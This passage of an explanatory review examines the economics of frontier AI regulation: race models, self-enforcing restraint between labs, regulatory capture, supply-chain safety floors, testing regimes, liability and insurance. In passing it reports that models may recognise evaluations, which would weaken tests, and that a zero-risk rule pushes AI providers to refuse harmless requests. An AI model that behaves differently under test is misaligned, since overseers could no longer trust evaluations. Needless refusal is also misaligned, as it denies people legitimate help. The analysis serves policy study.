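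$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The follower gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so *D* cancels out and leading beats following by π*V* − *I*. A company will therefore deploy first once *V* exceeds *I*/π, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

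As an invented example, suppose the investment is $100 billion, the AI is safe with 90 percent probability, and a catastrophe costs each side $10 trillion. A company will deploy for any prize above $111 billion, but expects to lose money unless the prize exceeds $1.2 trillion. If the catastrophe would cost each side $100 trillion, the prize needed to break even rises to $11.2 trillion, but the company will still deploy for any prize above $111 billion.

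The loss cancels exactly only if a catastrophe is equally likely whichever developer deploys. If the rival's AI were one percentage point less likely to cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, waiting would reduce the expected loss by $100 billion, and the smallest prize worth racing for would double to $222 billion. Conversely, a developer that thinks its own AI is ten points safer than its rival's has a reason to go first even if the prize is worthless, because it expects that doing so will reduce the expected loss by $1 trillion. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium", and it makes the people who most fear a catastrophe the most eager to race.

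The bigger assumption is that somebody else will deploy if this company doesn't. If the rival would wait as well, there would be no catastrophe and *D* would count in full. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the period before a race, and that once the race is under way each side must assume the other will accelerate. That may be true of two governments that never speak to each other, but it is less obvious for companies that can watch each other's releases and respond.

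A penalty that falls only on the company deploying an unsafe AI does not cancel out. In the example, every $1 trillion of liability raises the smallest prize worth racing for by $111 billion. The company would have to post the money beforehand, since there may be nobody left to collect it later. The liability would have to be 2*D*, or $20 trillion, to make the company as cautious as would be best for both sides together. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much when *D* is global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the winnings would also work, but in this example the share would have to be about 48 percent.

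### When rivals can restrain each other without a regulator

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. While the more advanced company is above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits. "Pacing" means keeping level with the threshold instead of racing past it.

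Whether the companies pace depends on the size of the risk. Let *g* be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the top speed of development. Let α be how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. λ is the average disaster risk from racing, suitably weighted over time. Then:

- If λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and lasting restraint is impossible when they start level.
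- If λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not.

Suppose that racing makes a company's profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, while its rival's racing slows that growth by 10 points. The limits are then a 10 percent and a 20 percent chance of disaster per year. When the chance is between these limits, each company wants to pace if the other paces and race if the other races. The threat of racing forever after any breach is enough to keep both pacing. A regulator could help simply by getting both to start pacing at the same time, and the rule would need little enforcement afterwards.

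With these invented numbers, though, a yearly risk of 5 percent would not slow the companies at all, since they stand to lose only their profits. That risk is far above what society should accept in Growiec and Prettner's baseline. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took any of society's losses into account. Companies are therefore least likely to restrain themselves when the risk is intolerable to the public but acceptable to shareholders, and the case for a common rule is strongest there. Pacing can also fail if the companies start too far above the safety threshold, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

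Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out can build a lead that it keeps even after the rival starts racing too. In the range where both outcomes are stable, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. The formula gives a maximum delay of about eight months if the yearly risk is 11 percent, and four years if it is 15 percent, assuming the growth figures above, a discount rate of 25 percent a year, a constant risk above the threshold and safety advancing at half of top speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much risk to take. Here a company can also use it to punish a rival that starts racing.

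Developers might also cooperate on safety research alone, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes. The models differ on how this would affect the speed of development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing then has less of an advantage over keeping level with safety. In Gan's model, it encourages every developer to go faster, although the total risk still falls.

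### A national rule when foreign rivals continue

No legislature can bind every developer in the world. Gan's race model leaves out foreign rivals, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose two of the three developers are American, and a US law slows both to the pace of the common rule while the foreign one keeps racing. The two American developers contribute two-thirds of the common rule's *H* of 0.06, and the foreign one contributes a third of the racing *H* of 1.39. The total is about 0.50, which means a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. The national rule would achieve about half the reduction in risk that a worldwide rule could. If the foreign developer were less careful than the Americans, or sped up, the gain would be smaller.

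The Americans would also finish more than four years after their rival. Many people in government and the industry consider this decisive. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Against Racing to AGI*, writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, a rule that makes that victory much more likely could do more harm than good. This reasoning is dangerous because both sides can use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

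Abiri replies that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in the thirteen months to early 2025, so a few months' advantage isn't worth giving up safety for. This is a good argument against expecting speed to bring permanent dominance, but it also implies that a country that slows down could quickly fall behind. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules needn't slow companies at all, and that clear rules even attract investment. That may be true of testing and reporting requirements, but not of a limit on pace, which works only by slowing companies down. The objection from foreign competition is therefore strongest against limits on pace, which are the rules that reduce risk most in Gan's model.

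A leading country has some room to slow down, because it would stay in first place after a delay shorter than its lead. Part of the follower's progress also comes from learning what the leader has done. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that this source of progress runs out as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than one would expect from the size of its lead.

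For longer delays, the countries would need an agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling a safety treaty "fanciful" and disputes the claim. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a treaty could enforce itself if the risk were high enough and each side could see what the other was doing. In Gan's two-country model, cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frontier, and the less time the other has to respond.

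## Economic theory: why government may do no better

The race models compare developers' actual behavior with their behavior under a well-chosen common rule, but they leave out the government that would have to choose it. From the 1940s onwards, several economists studied what happens when the people who correct markets have limited knowledge, limited budgets and aims of their own. Most of their arguments support only the conclusion that intervention may fail, and how likely that is depends on the industry. Critics of regulation often cite these arguments as if they ruled it out.

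### Harm runs in both directions

Pigou asked how to restrain a railway that burns its neighbours' trees. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, replied that saving the trees harms the railway, so the choice is which of the two harms to allow. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray into a farmer's field. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it still costs him $3. The herd ends up the same size either way, and the law determines only who pays.

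This works only if bargaining takes no money or effort, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes Coase's bargains as a "convenient fiction" for exposing the errors of Pigou's followers, and adds that Coase never meant to propose a theorem.

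Coase argued that government, like bargaining, is expensive, that officials are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors, and that general rules also cover cases they don't fit. He therefore concluded that regulation will not necessarily beat the market, and that doing nothing is sometimes best. But he thought regulation could well improve matters when a harm such as smoke affects so many people that private deals would cost too much.

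A catastrophe caused by AI is an extreme case of this. The six-week delay in the earlier example has a net gain of $6 billion, or 75 cents for each of eight billion people, so a deal that cost more than that per person to arrange would not be worth making. Paying developers to wait would also reward any company that announced a dangerous project just to be paid to drop it.

Coase's point that harm is reciprocal still applies. Delaying a model hurts the patients and customers it would have helped, and the potential victims of a model can sometimes prevent the damage more cheaply than its developer can. If a hospital can repair its software for $1 million, while stopping a model from finding the flaw would cost $10 million, the hospital should make the repair. Ordinary people could take no similar precaution against extinction.

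### Comparing real markets with real governments

Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) is the best-known warning against assuming that government will do better than the market. It criticizes Kenneth Arrow's argument that private companies invest too little in invention because it is risky, so government or some other non-profit body should finance it. Demsetz accepted that markets fall short of an ideal, but argued that nobody can tell from the market alone whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who gives the prize to the second contestant after watching only the first.

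Demsetz called this the "grass is always greener" fallacy, and he found two more in Arrow's paper. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore the cost of a remedy. Some insurance doesn't exist because it would cost more to provide than it is worth, just as some iron ore stays in the ground because it is too expensive to mine. The "people could be different" fallacy is to compare the real world with one in which, for example, insured people are as careful as uninsured ones.

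The insurance argument applies poorly to frontier AI. In Demsetz's example, the person who goes without insurance bears the risk and can decide that coverage isn't worth the price. When Anthropic can't insure against a catastrophe, most of the uninsured loss falls on people who had no part in the decision. An externality then remains, whatever the reason insurance is missing.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three fallacies in AI policy:

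- **The grass is always greener.** Some proposals for licensing and compulsory audits describe what companies do badly without explaining why a government with less expertise and slower procedures would do better.
- **The free lunch.** Article 4 of China's interim rules on generative AI sets what Zhang calls a zero-risk standard. It pushes providers to refuse harmless requests, so the public loses useful answers.
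- **People could be different.** Some researchers want a legal duty on language models to tell the truth, or to explain their decisions more fully than any human can. Zhang thinks they are comparing AI with a world in which people are never careless or biased.

Zhang's examples of impossible standards are persuasive, but his case for self-regulation is weaker. He writes that companies under enough market pressure will keep reducing the risks of their systems voluntarily, especially where users can see the improvement. As Tsoy's model showed, this is plausible for faults that hurt customers, but not for harm to other people. Zhang also asks policymakers to consider how much AI increases existing risks. This makes sense for bias and misinformation, but the risk of losing control of machines more capable than humans is new.

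Zhang doesn't claim to refute any particular proposal, and he asks policymakers to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the status quo too, as Demsetz's test requires. Someone who shows that governments are slow and open to lobbying has examined only government intervention. To defend the status quo, they must also show that voluntary commitments and lawsuits will perform better.

### What officials and companies want

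In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed politics with the assumptions economists use for markets. Their approach, known as public choice, assumes that politicians and officials are no more selfless than anyone else. Politicians want votes, and officials may want bigger budgets or an easier life. Neither group pays for its mistakes with its own money. Public policy will therefore serve the public only so far as elections, courts and other institutions make that worthwhile for the people in charge.

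George Stigler applied similar reasoning to industry in 1971. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping new competitors out. The benefits go to a few companies while the costs are spread over many customers, so the companies have much more reason to organise than the customers do. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which mainly benefits the industry.

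Suppose a licensing rule for AI costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and earns three incumbent developers $50 million each. The customers lose $200 million and the developers gain $150 million, so the rule fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Each developer could sensibly spend millions on lobbying for it, while a customer has little reason to give up an afternoon opposing it to save $2.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement are shaped to suit the regulated firms. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator who can't understand a model without help from its developer will tend to see the problem as the developer does. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to capture because a few companies hold most of the expertise and nearly all of the information about their own models.

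The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how regulatory capture could happen in AI. Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds helped bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. R Street compares sincere AI safety advocates to the Baptists and leading developers to the bootleggers. It argues that competition gives these developers a strong motive to seek capture, because leadership has moved among five or six companies and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. A costly rule could protect the leading developers from smaller rivals.

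Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also starts from public choice, but he worries more about the professions that AI threatens than about technology companies, which he observes have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. A central regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies a single place to lobby for restrictions, such as a requirement that a licensed human check an AI's work. Such rules could make AI less useful without making catastrophe less likely.

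Both are predictions from incentives, and neither shows that a particular rule is bad. A company may profit from a rule that also protects the public, so a critic still has to examine what the rule does. Capture might even reduce the danger by accident. In Gan's race model, fewer developers mean less danger, so a rule that drove out one competitor could raise prices and still make a disaster less likely. Capture is more worrying when it leaves the leading developers free to race while everyone believes that a regulator is controlling the danger.

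Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1979 that public agencies fail in systematic ways even without lobbying. Their output is hard to measure, they usually have no competitor, and they don't go bankrupt. They therefore tend to pursue internal goals, such as growth or completing procedures, while their costs rise and their actions have unplanned side effects. Wolf called these goals "internalities", by analogy with externalities.

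This problem would be severe for a regulator of catastrophic AI risk. In most years no catastrophe will happen whether or not the regulator works well, so its managers will be tempted to measure performance by counting reports and inspections. Ball complains that existing AI rules already add paperwork without settling what counts as responsible use of AI. He also points out that legislators wrote many model-size thresholds before developers began improving models through extra reasoning training, and that those thresholds would have missed some of the most advanced systems.

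An agency can also lack the money to do its job properly. Ball's example is the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems even though both parties in Congress supported the controls. But safety teams inside companies share much of the problem Wolf describes, because the disasters they prevent are hard to measure and their budgets compete with products whose revenue is visible every month.

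### What a regulator needs to know

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that central planners, even honest ones, will generally use resources worse than people who trade with each other. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge that a vessel is about to sail half empty, and no central authority can collect all of it in time. Prices let people act on such knowledge without having it themselves. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why.

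This is a good argument against having a federal agency tell every travel company how to use a chatbot. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because the people in danger take no part in the trade, so a model's price carries little information about the harm they might suffer. The relevant knowledge is also concentrated enough that a regulator could gather most of it by visiting a handful of companies, which reduces Hayek's problem but increases the risk of regulatory capture. The regulator would still need staff who understand what they find. Ball thinks public pay scales and slow hiring make such people hard to hire, but he accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited capable staff.

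A rule can also do some good without being exact. In the earlier example of a $50 billion accident, any safety floor between the developer's own choice of $161 million and about $1,161 million would lower the total expected cost, before counting enforcement costs. The regulator could demand almost three times the best amount and still leave society slightly better off. If the developer already bore half of the harm, only a floor between $322 million and about $481 million would help. A regulator's ignorance is therefore most harmful where the market already works fairly well. The range would also be narrower if the floor delayed useful products.

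Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best in 1956. It holds that if an economy departs from the ideal in one respect that nobody can fix, moving closer to the ideal in another may make things worse.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer without close rivals pays $4 to supply each unit of AI use, and each unit does $5 of harm to outsiders. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 16 − *P* million units. The developer's most profitable price is $10, at which it sells 6 million units. The total cost to society is $9 per unit, so the best quantity is the 7 million units customers would buy at that price. The developer therefore already sells too little. A Pigouvian tax of $5 per unit raises the price to $12.50 and cuts sales to 3.5 million, even further below the best quantity.

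| | Harm of $5 a unit | Harm of $11 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain to society without a tax | $24.0m | −$12.0m |
| Net gain with a tax equal to the harm | $18.4m | $0.4m |

The textbook tax makes society worse off when the harm is $5 a unit and better off when it is $11. Market power can offset a moderate externality but not a very large one. The example also assumes that the developer can't make its product safer, although encouraging it to do so is the main purpose of a tax on harm.

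Gan finds that racing developers speed up when they face a safety floor. This is a second-best problem, and it matters more for frontier AI. Removing a clumsy regulation can also make matters worse while other distortions remain, so the theory of the second best doesn't favour leaving markets alone. Each change has to be judged on its own effects.

### Would governments make AI more dangerous?

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, uses public choice theory to argue against government control of AI. Politicians answer to their own country's voters at the next election, but most of the harm from human extinction would fall on foreigners and future generations. Governments also want military power and favour small, well-organised groups. Tabarrok concludes that they will neglect extinction risk, advance AI for military use and restrict beneficial civilian uses. He cites nuclear technology,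 which governments raced to turn into weapons while civilian nuclear power stagnated.

He doubts that successful lobbying by safety advocates would help, because politicians can redirect it. At a 2023 Senate hearing, for example, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

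National borders alone can't explain why a government would neglect the risk of extinction, since extinction would kill its own voters too. The case for heavy spending on the risk doesn't depend on future generations either, since Jones's baseline left them out. Tabarrok's argument therefore depends mainly on politicians looking no further than the next election, or not believing in the danger. Military competition is a better reason for concern. A law for private developers wouldn't stop a government from building its own dangerous systems, and might leave it with fewer competitors.

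In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for being short-sighted would hand the problem to companies that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies are better at looking ahead because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no similar incentive. But a buyer won't pay more for a farm because the river downstream is clean, so the farmer's incentive doesn't protect the neighbours, who are the ones an externality harms. Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and said the question was whether government could be relied on to improve them.

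Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, complained that the post ignored what advocates of regulation believe. He wrote that they know rules often don't work as intended, but support some because they expect a world without any to be worse. He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen if nobody regulated AGI, which applies Demsetz's test to the status quo.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was not convinced that advocates had thought hard about capture, since he had seen almost no writing on it. He distrusted the argument that a risky policy is justified because everything else is doomed. If the pessimists are wrong, he argued, their policy might do great damage for nothing, either by bringing about a totalitarian government or by handing AI to officials who are worse at aligning it than companies. Kokotajlo replied that he had often raised capture himself and thought it the most likely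 outcome. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but is still sensible for a patient who will probably die without it.

The surgery comparison holds only if the patient is that ill, and much of the disagreement in the thread is about how great the danger is. Ngo observed that people who put the chance of doom at 10 percent might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, proposed a minimum benefit for a one-year pause. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, so if AI could save them, a pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The minimum would be lower if AI took years to prevent most deaths. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who think mainly about the present generation, and guessed that a well-timed one-year pause would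 reduce the danger by ten percentage points or more. Barnett doubted that a pause would help in the ways proposed.

A commenter, Rudi C, argued that extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that he arguably had, and that his parents certainly had. He thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely, and he supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Fear of a too-powerful government can therefore be a reason for regulation as well as against it. It is a strong reason not to give one agency control of the most capable models, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that makes companies publish what their models can do.

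### Designing around capture

Kokotajlo's minimum was close to such a law. Developers would have to disclose the capabilities of their internal systems and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. Outsiders could then check the developers' claims, which would make it harder for a regulator and a company to settle matters privately. He also thought a plain pause would be harder to capture than a complicated scheme of tests and exemptions, though less likely to happen.

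Ball's design relies on competition between private regulators to keep standards from becoming needlessly expensive. A government commission would license the regulators, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would set technical standards and audit its members yearly. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers do by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People who think lawsuits work better could compare the two systems.

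Developers might pick the most lenient regulator. Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. To keep regulators independent, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry, though a strict limit would deprive regulators of some of the expertise they need.

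R Street goes further and would rely on voluntary standards bodies, insurers and other private providers of rules. It expects a provider that certifies unsafe models to lose credibility and customers. Its examples include credit-rating agencies, but before the 2008 financial crisis, banks issuing mortgage securities paid these agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Users may also accept a lenient provider if the harm falls on somebody else. Ball's scheme handles this better because a public commission supervises the private regulators, but the commission is a single government body that companies could try to capture too.

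The main penalty Ball proposes, the loss of a licence, applies only after a regulator's negligence is discovered, perhaps through a major accident. This is a serious weakness if the harm can't be undone.

### When there is no second attempt

Coase wanted policy to rest on patient study of how markets, companies and governments handle harm in practice. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, similarly asks regulators to prove that a problem exists and is systemic, define the result they want, list the alternatives, including no action, and then rank them. This is sound advice for biased hiring software, which produces plenty of data. But applying it strictly to extinction risk would always delay action, because there can be no record of past cases.

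When harm is irreversible, waiting for information is valuable. Suppose releasing a model brings $1 trillion of benefits if it is safe and does $10 trillion of damage if it isn't, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now is worth $450 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose a year's delay costs $100 billion but allows tests that would show for certain whether the model is safe. Waiting is then worth $850 billion on average, because the developer can cancel a dangerous model. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only $350 billion, and the developer should release the model at once.

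Regulation can also be hard to reverse. Tabarrok points to American environmental laws from the 1970s that now obstruct wind and solar power. A delay can't be undone for patients who die during it, and a government that has taken control of AI may not give it up. Still, extinction is permanent, while a legislature can usually repeal a licensing law that proves too strict. This favours temporary restrictions that are tied to research or tests that could settle the question, and that expire unless legislators vote to renew them.

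## Models of particular rules and of regulators' errors

Whether a government improves on the market depends a good deal on which rule it picks. Economists have modelled most of the proposed rules one at a time, and in several of these models, a version of the rule makes things worse. The rules also differ in how much a regulator must know to use them well.

### A floor on the wrong company

Many businesses adapt a general-purpose model to a particular use, such as summarising a hospital's patient notes. A legislature can put a safety floor on the original developer, on the adapting business, or on both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak floor on the adapting business alone can make the product less safe.

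In their game, the original developer moves first and invests in the model's safety and performance. The adapter then adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the main example, each company gets half, a unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding *x* units costs *x*². Each company therefore earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds and stops at 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

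Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and makes only the adapter responsible. The original developer can cut its contribution to zero, because the adapter must then supply the whole 0.4 or give up the product. The developer's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises. The adapter's profit from safety falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, and the product is less safe than it was without the law. In this example, any adapter-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor. With a lower floor, the developer earns more by keeping its original contribution, and a floor somewhat above 0.5 raises safety.

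Safety floors on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's total profit rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Both gain because each unit of safety earns money for both companies, while whoever adds it pays the full cost, so without a law they add too little. They could promise each other to add more, but the adapter moves last and would profit from breaking its promise unless the law made it binding.

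Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the company adapting an AI model. When costs rise with the square of investment, some weak standard of this kind will reduce safety whenever the adapter and the original developer would both invest in safety and performance without a law. This holds even if the companies can renegotiate their shares of the revenue. A standard that applies only to the original developer never reduces safety.

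A weak floor doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model of the same supply chain because its adapters respond differently to a less safe AI model. Tsoy's travel agencies raise the safety of whatever they receive to a target, so a floor below that target gives the provider no new reason to cut back. Without a law, Laufer's adapter adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back gets a less safe product and loses revenue. The weak floor removes most of that loss. The danger of backfiring is therefore greatest where businesses don't normally make up for the faults of the models they buy.

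Harmful safety floors lie just below the level of safety companies already supply, so a regulator has to know that level to avoid setting one. The original developer profits from such a floor and so has a reason to lobby for it. But both models concern safety that customers pay for, and neither includes harm to outsiders.

### Setting a price or setting a limit

A government that wants developers to test their models for longer could require a fixed number of months of testing or charge them for each month they skip. If the regulator knows everything, both give the same result. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which does less damage when companies know their own costs and the regulator doesn't.

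Let *c* be the amount by which the cost of a further month rises with each month of testing, *b* the amount by which its benefit to society falls, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. The average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

A price is better if costs change faster than benefits, and a limit is better if benefits change faster than costs.

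Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra month of testing costs $1 billion more than the month before and brings $4 billion less benefit, and that every month costs $2 billion more than the regulator thinks. The best test is 0.4 months shorter than the regulator planned. A fixed order therefore makes the test 0.4 months too long and wastes $0.4 billion. Under a charge, the developer cuts the test by two months, which makes it 1.6 months too short and wastes $6.4 billion. If the cost instead rises by $4 billion each month and the benefit falls by $1 billion, the order still wastes $0.4 billion but the charge wastes only $25 million.

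Spam does harm roughly in proportion to its volume, so a charge on it would be fairly safe. A limit suits a danger that appears suddenly, such as a model becoming able to help someone make a biological weapon, because a small misjudgement by the developer could then do great harm. Weitzman's rule doesn't help a regulator who is wrong about the harm, because that error causes the same loss under either instrument unless it is correlated with the error about costs.

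### Learning about harm before it spreads

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster, when people learn more about the danger over time. In their model, adoption should start slowly, because later adopters know more, and then speed up if the danger doesn't appear. Joshua Gans argued in 2024 that if people learn about AI's harms only by using it, faster adoption may be justified, provided that they can reverse the adoption. His argument fits a biased hiring tool fairly well, because a company can withdraw the tool, but it doesn't fit a model that thieves could copy or a failure that kills many people.

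Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a way to learn from limited use. They assume that developers expect less harm than everyone else does, and that the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs.

Suppose an app is worth $100 to each user, and each additional user does a little harm to all 1,000 people in a town, including the developer. Society expects the harm to be 15 cents per person, or $150 in total, so nobody should release the app. The developer expects only 5 cents per person. Without any rules, it compares the $100 price with the 5 cents of harm it expects to suffer itself, and releases the app. If it has to pay for all the harm that actually occurs, through liability or a tax on past damage, it expects to lose $50 per user and still releases the app. Making a company pay for the harm it causes therefore isn't enough if the company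 wrongly believes that the app's benefits exceed the harm.

A tax set in advance, at a rate that reflects the regulator's estimate of $150, would stop the release. But in the model the regulator also wants the developer to run a test of the right size, and taxes are a poor way to achieve this. More optimistic developers run larger tests at any given tax rate, and if the regulator asks them what they believe, they will pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate.

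The best size for a test depends on what the information is worth. If the chance of learning the true harm equals the square root of the share of the population that takes part, the best share is Λ²/4, where Λ is the expected benefit of being able to decide after learning the truth, divided by the expected cost of each extra tester, both in present values. If society puts Λ at 0.5 and a developer puts it at 1, society wants about 6 percent of the population in the test, while the developer wants 25 percent.

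Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose direct limits. If the expected harm is small, the regulator lets the developer release the app at once. Otherwise it caps the number of testers, then approves the app or orders its withdrawal after the test. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome even when the developer couldn't pay for all the harm. Britain's financial regulator has run a similar scheme for new financial products since 2015.

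The result is limited because the model defines the best outcome by society's beliefs, and the regulator acts on exactly those beliefs. If the true harm were 5 cents, the regulator would block an app that brings a net gain of $50 per user, and this would still be ideal by the model's definition. The test can correct such a mistake only if it is informative, and Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that models may recognise tests is a reason to doubt that it would be. The model also assumes that the test itself can't cause a catastrophe and that the developer has no rivals. Rivals might make the regulator's job harder. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by Callander and Li in which a regulator gets less reliable information from better-informed companies when they compete.

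In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) assumed that everyone had the same beliefs, and reached a different answer. Full liability was enough by itself as long as developers could pay. If they couldn't, compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, provided tests were cheap. Approval alone was not enough, because developers also chose how novel to make their systems and would choose ones that were too risky. The 2025 version leaves out this choice because it starts with a finished algorithm. Approval before release may therefore work less well for frontier AI than that version suggests, since much of the danger depends on what developers decide to train.

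### Damages after a near miss

An advantage of liability is that a court can see what happened before it rules, but after the worst disasters there may be nobody left to pay damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller accident that reveals it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. The developer would then pay for the worst risks while it still had the money.

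To get the incentive right, the damages should equal the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the chance of the warning accident. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, the court should award $100 billion. Anthropic could just about pay that from the $212 billion in cash and new capital mentioned earlier. If the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $1 trillion, which Anthropic couldn't pay. So the proposal works best for dangers that usually cause a warning accident first, and it doesn't work for a catastrophe that comes without warning.

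A court would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, and an estimate ten times too high would bankrupt a developer that deserved a much smaller penalty. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For a near miss that did $50 million of damage, that suggests a ceiling of about $450 million. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal depends on a duty to report them.

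### Compulsory insurance

Insurers could collect money from developers before anything goes wrong. But insurance could also make developers more careless, since the insurer pays for accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to control risk outweigh the carelessness their cover encourages.

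The developer in the earlier $50 billion example owns $5 billion and spends $161 million on safety. A rule could require it to buy $20 billion of insurance, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives as roughly the most that any company can buy commercially. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and charges a premium equal to the expected payout, the developer behaves as if it had $25 billion at stake. It then spends $322 million on safety, and the chance of the accident falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. With $2 billion of insurance, it spends $195 million and the chance falls to 1.4 percent.

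If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it charges both the same. The developer then keeps spending $161 million, because an accident bigger than its cover would still ruin it. It would have no financial reason to prevent a smaller accident that the policy paid for in full.

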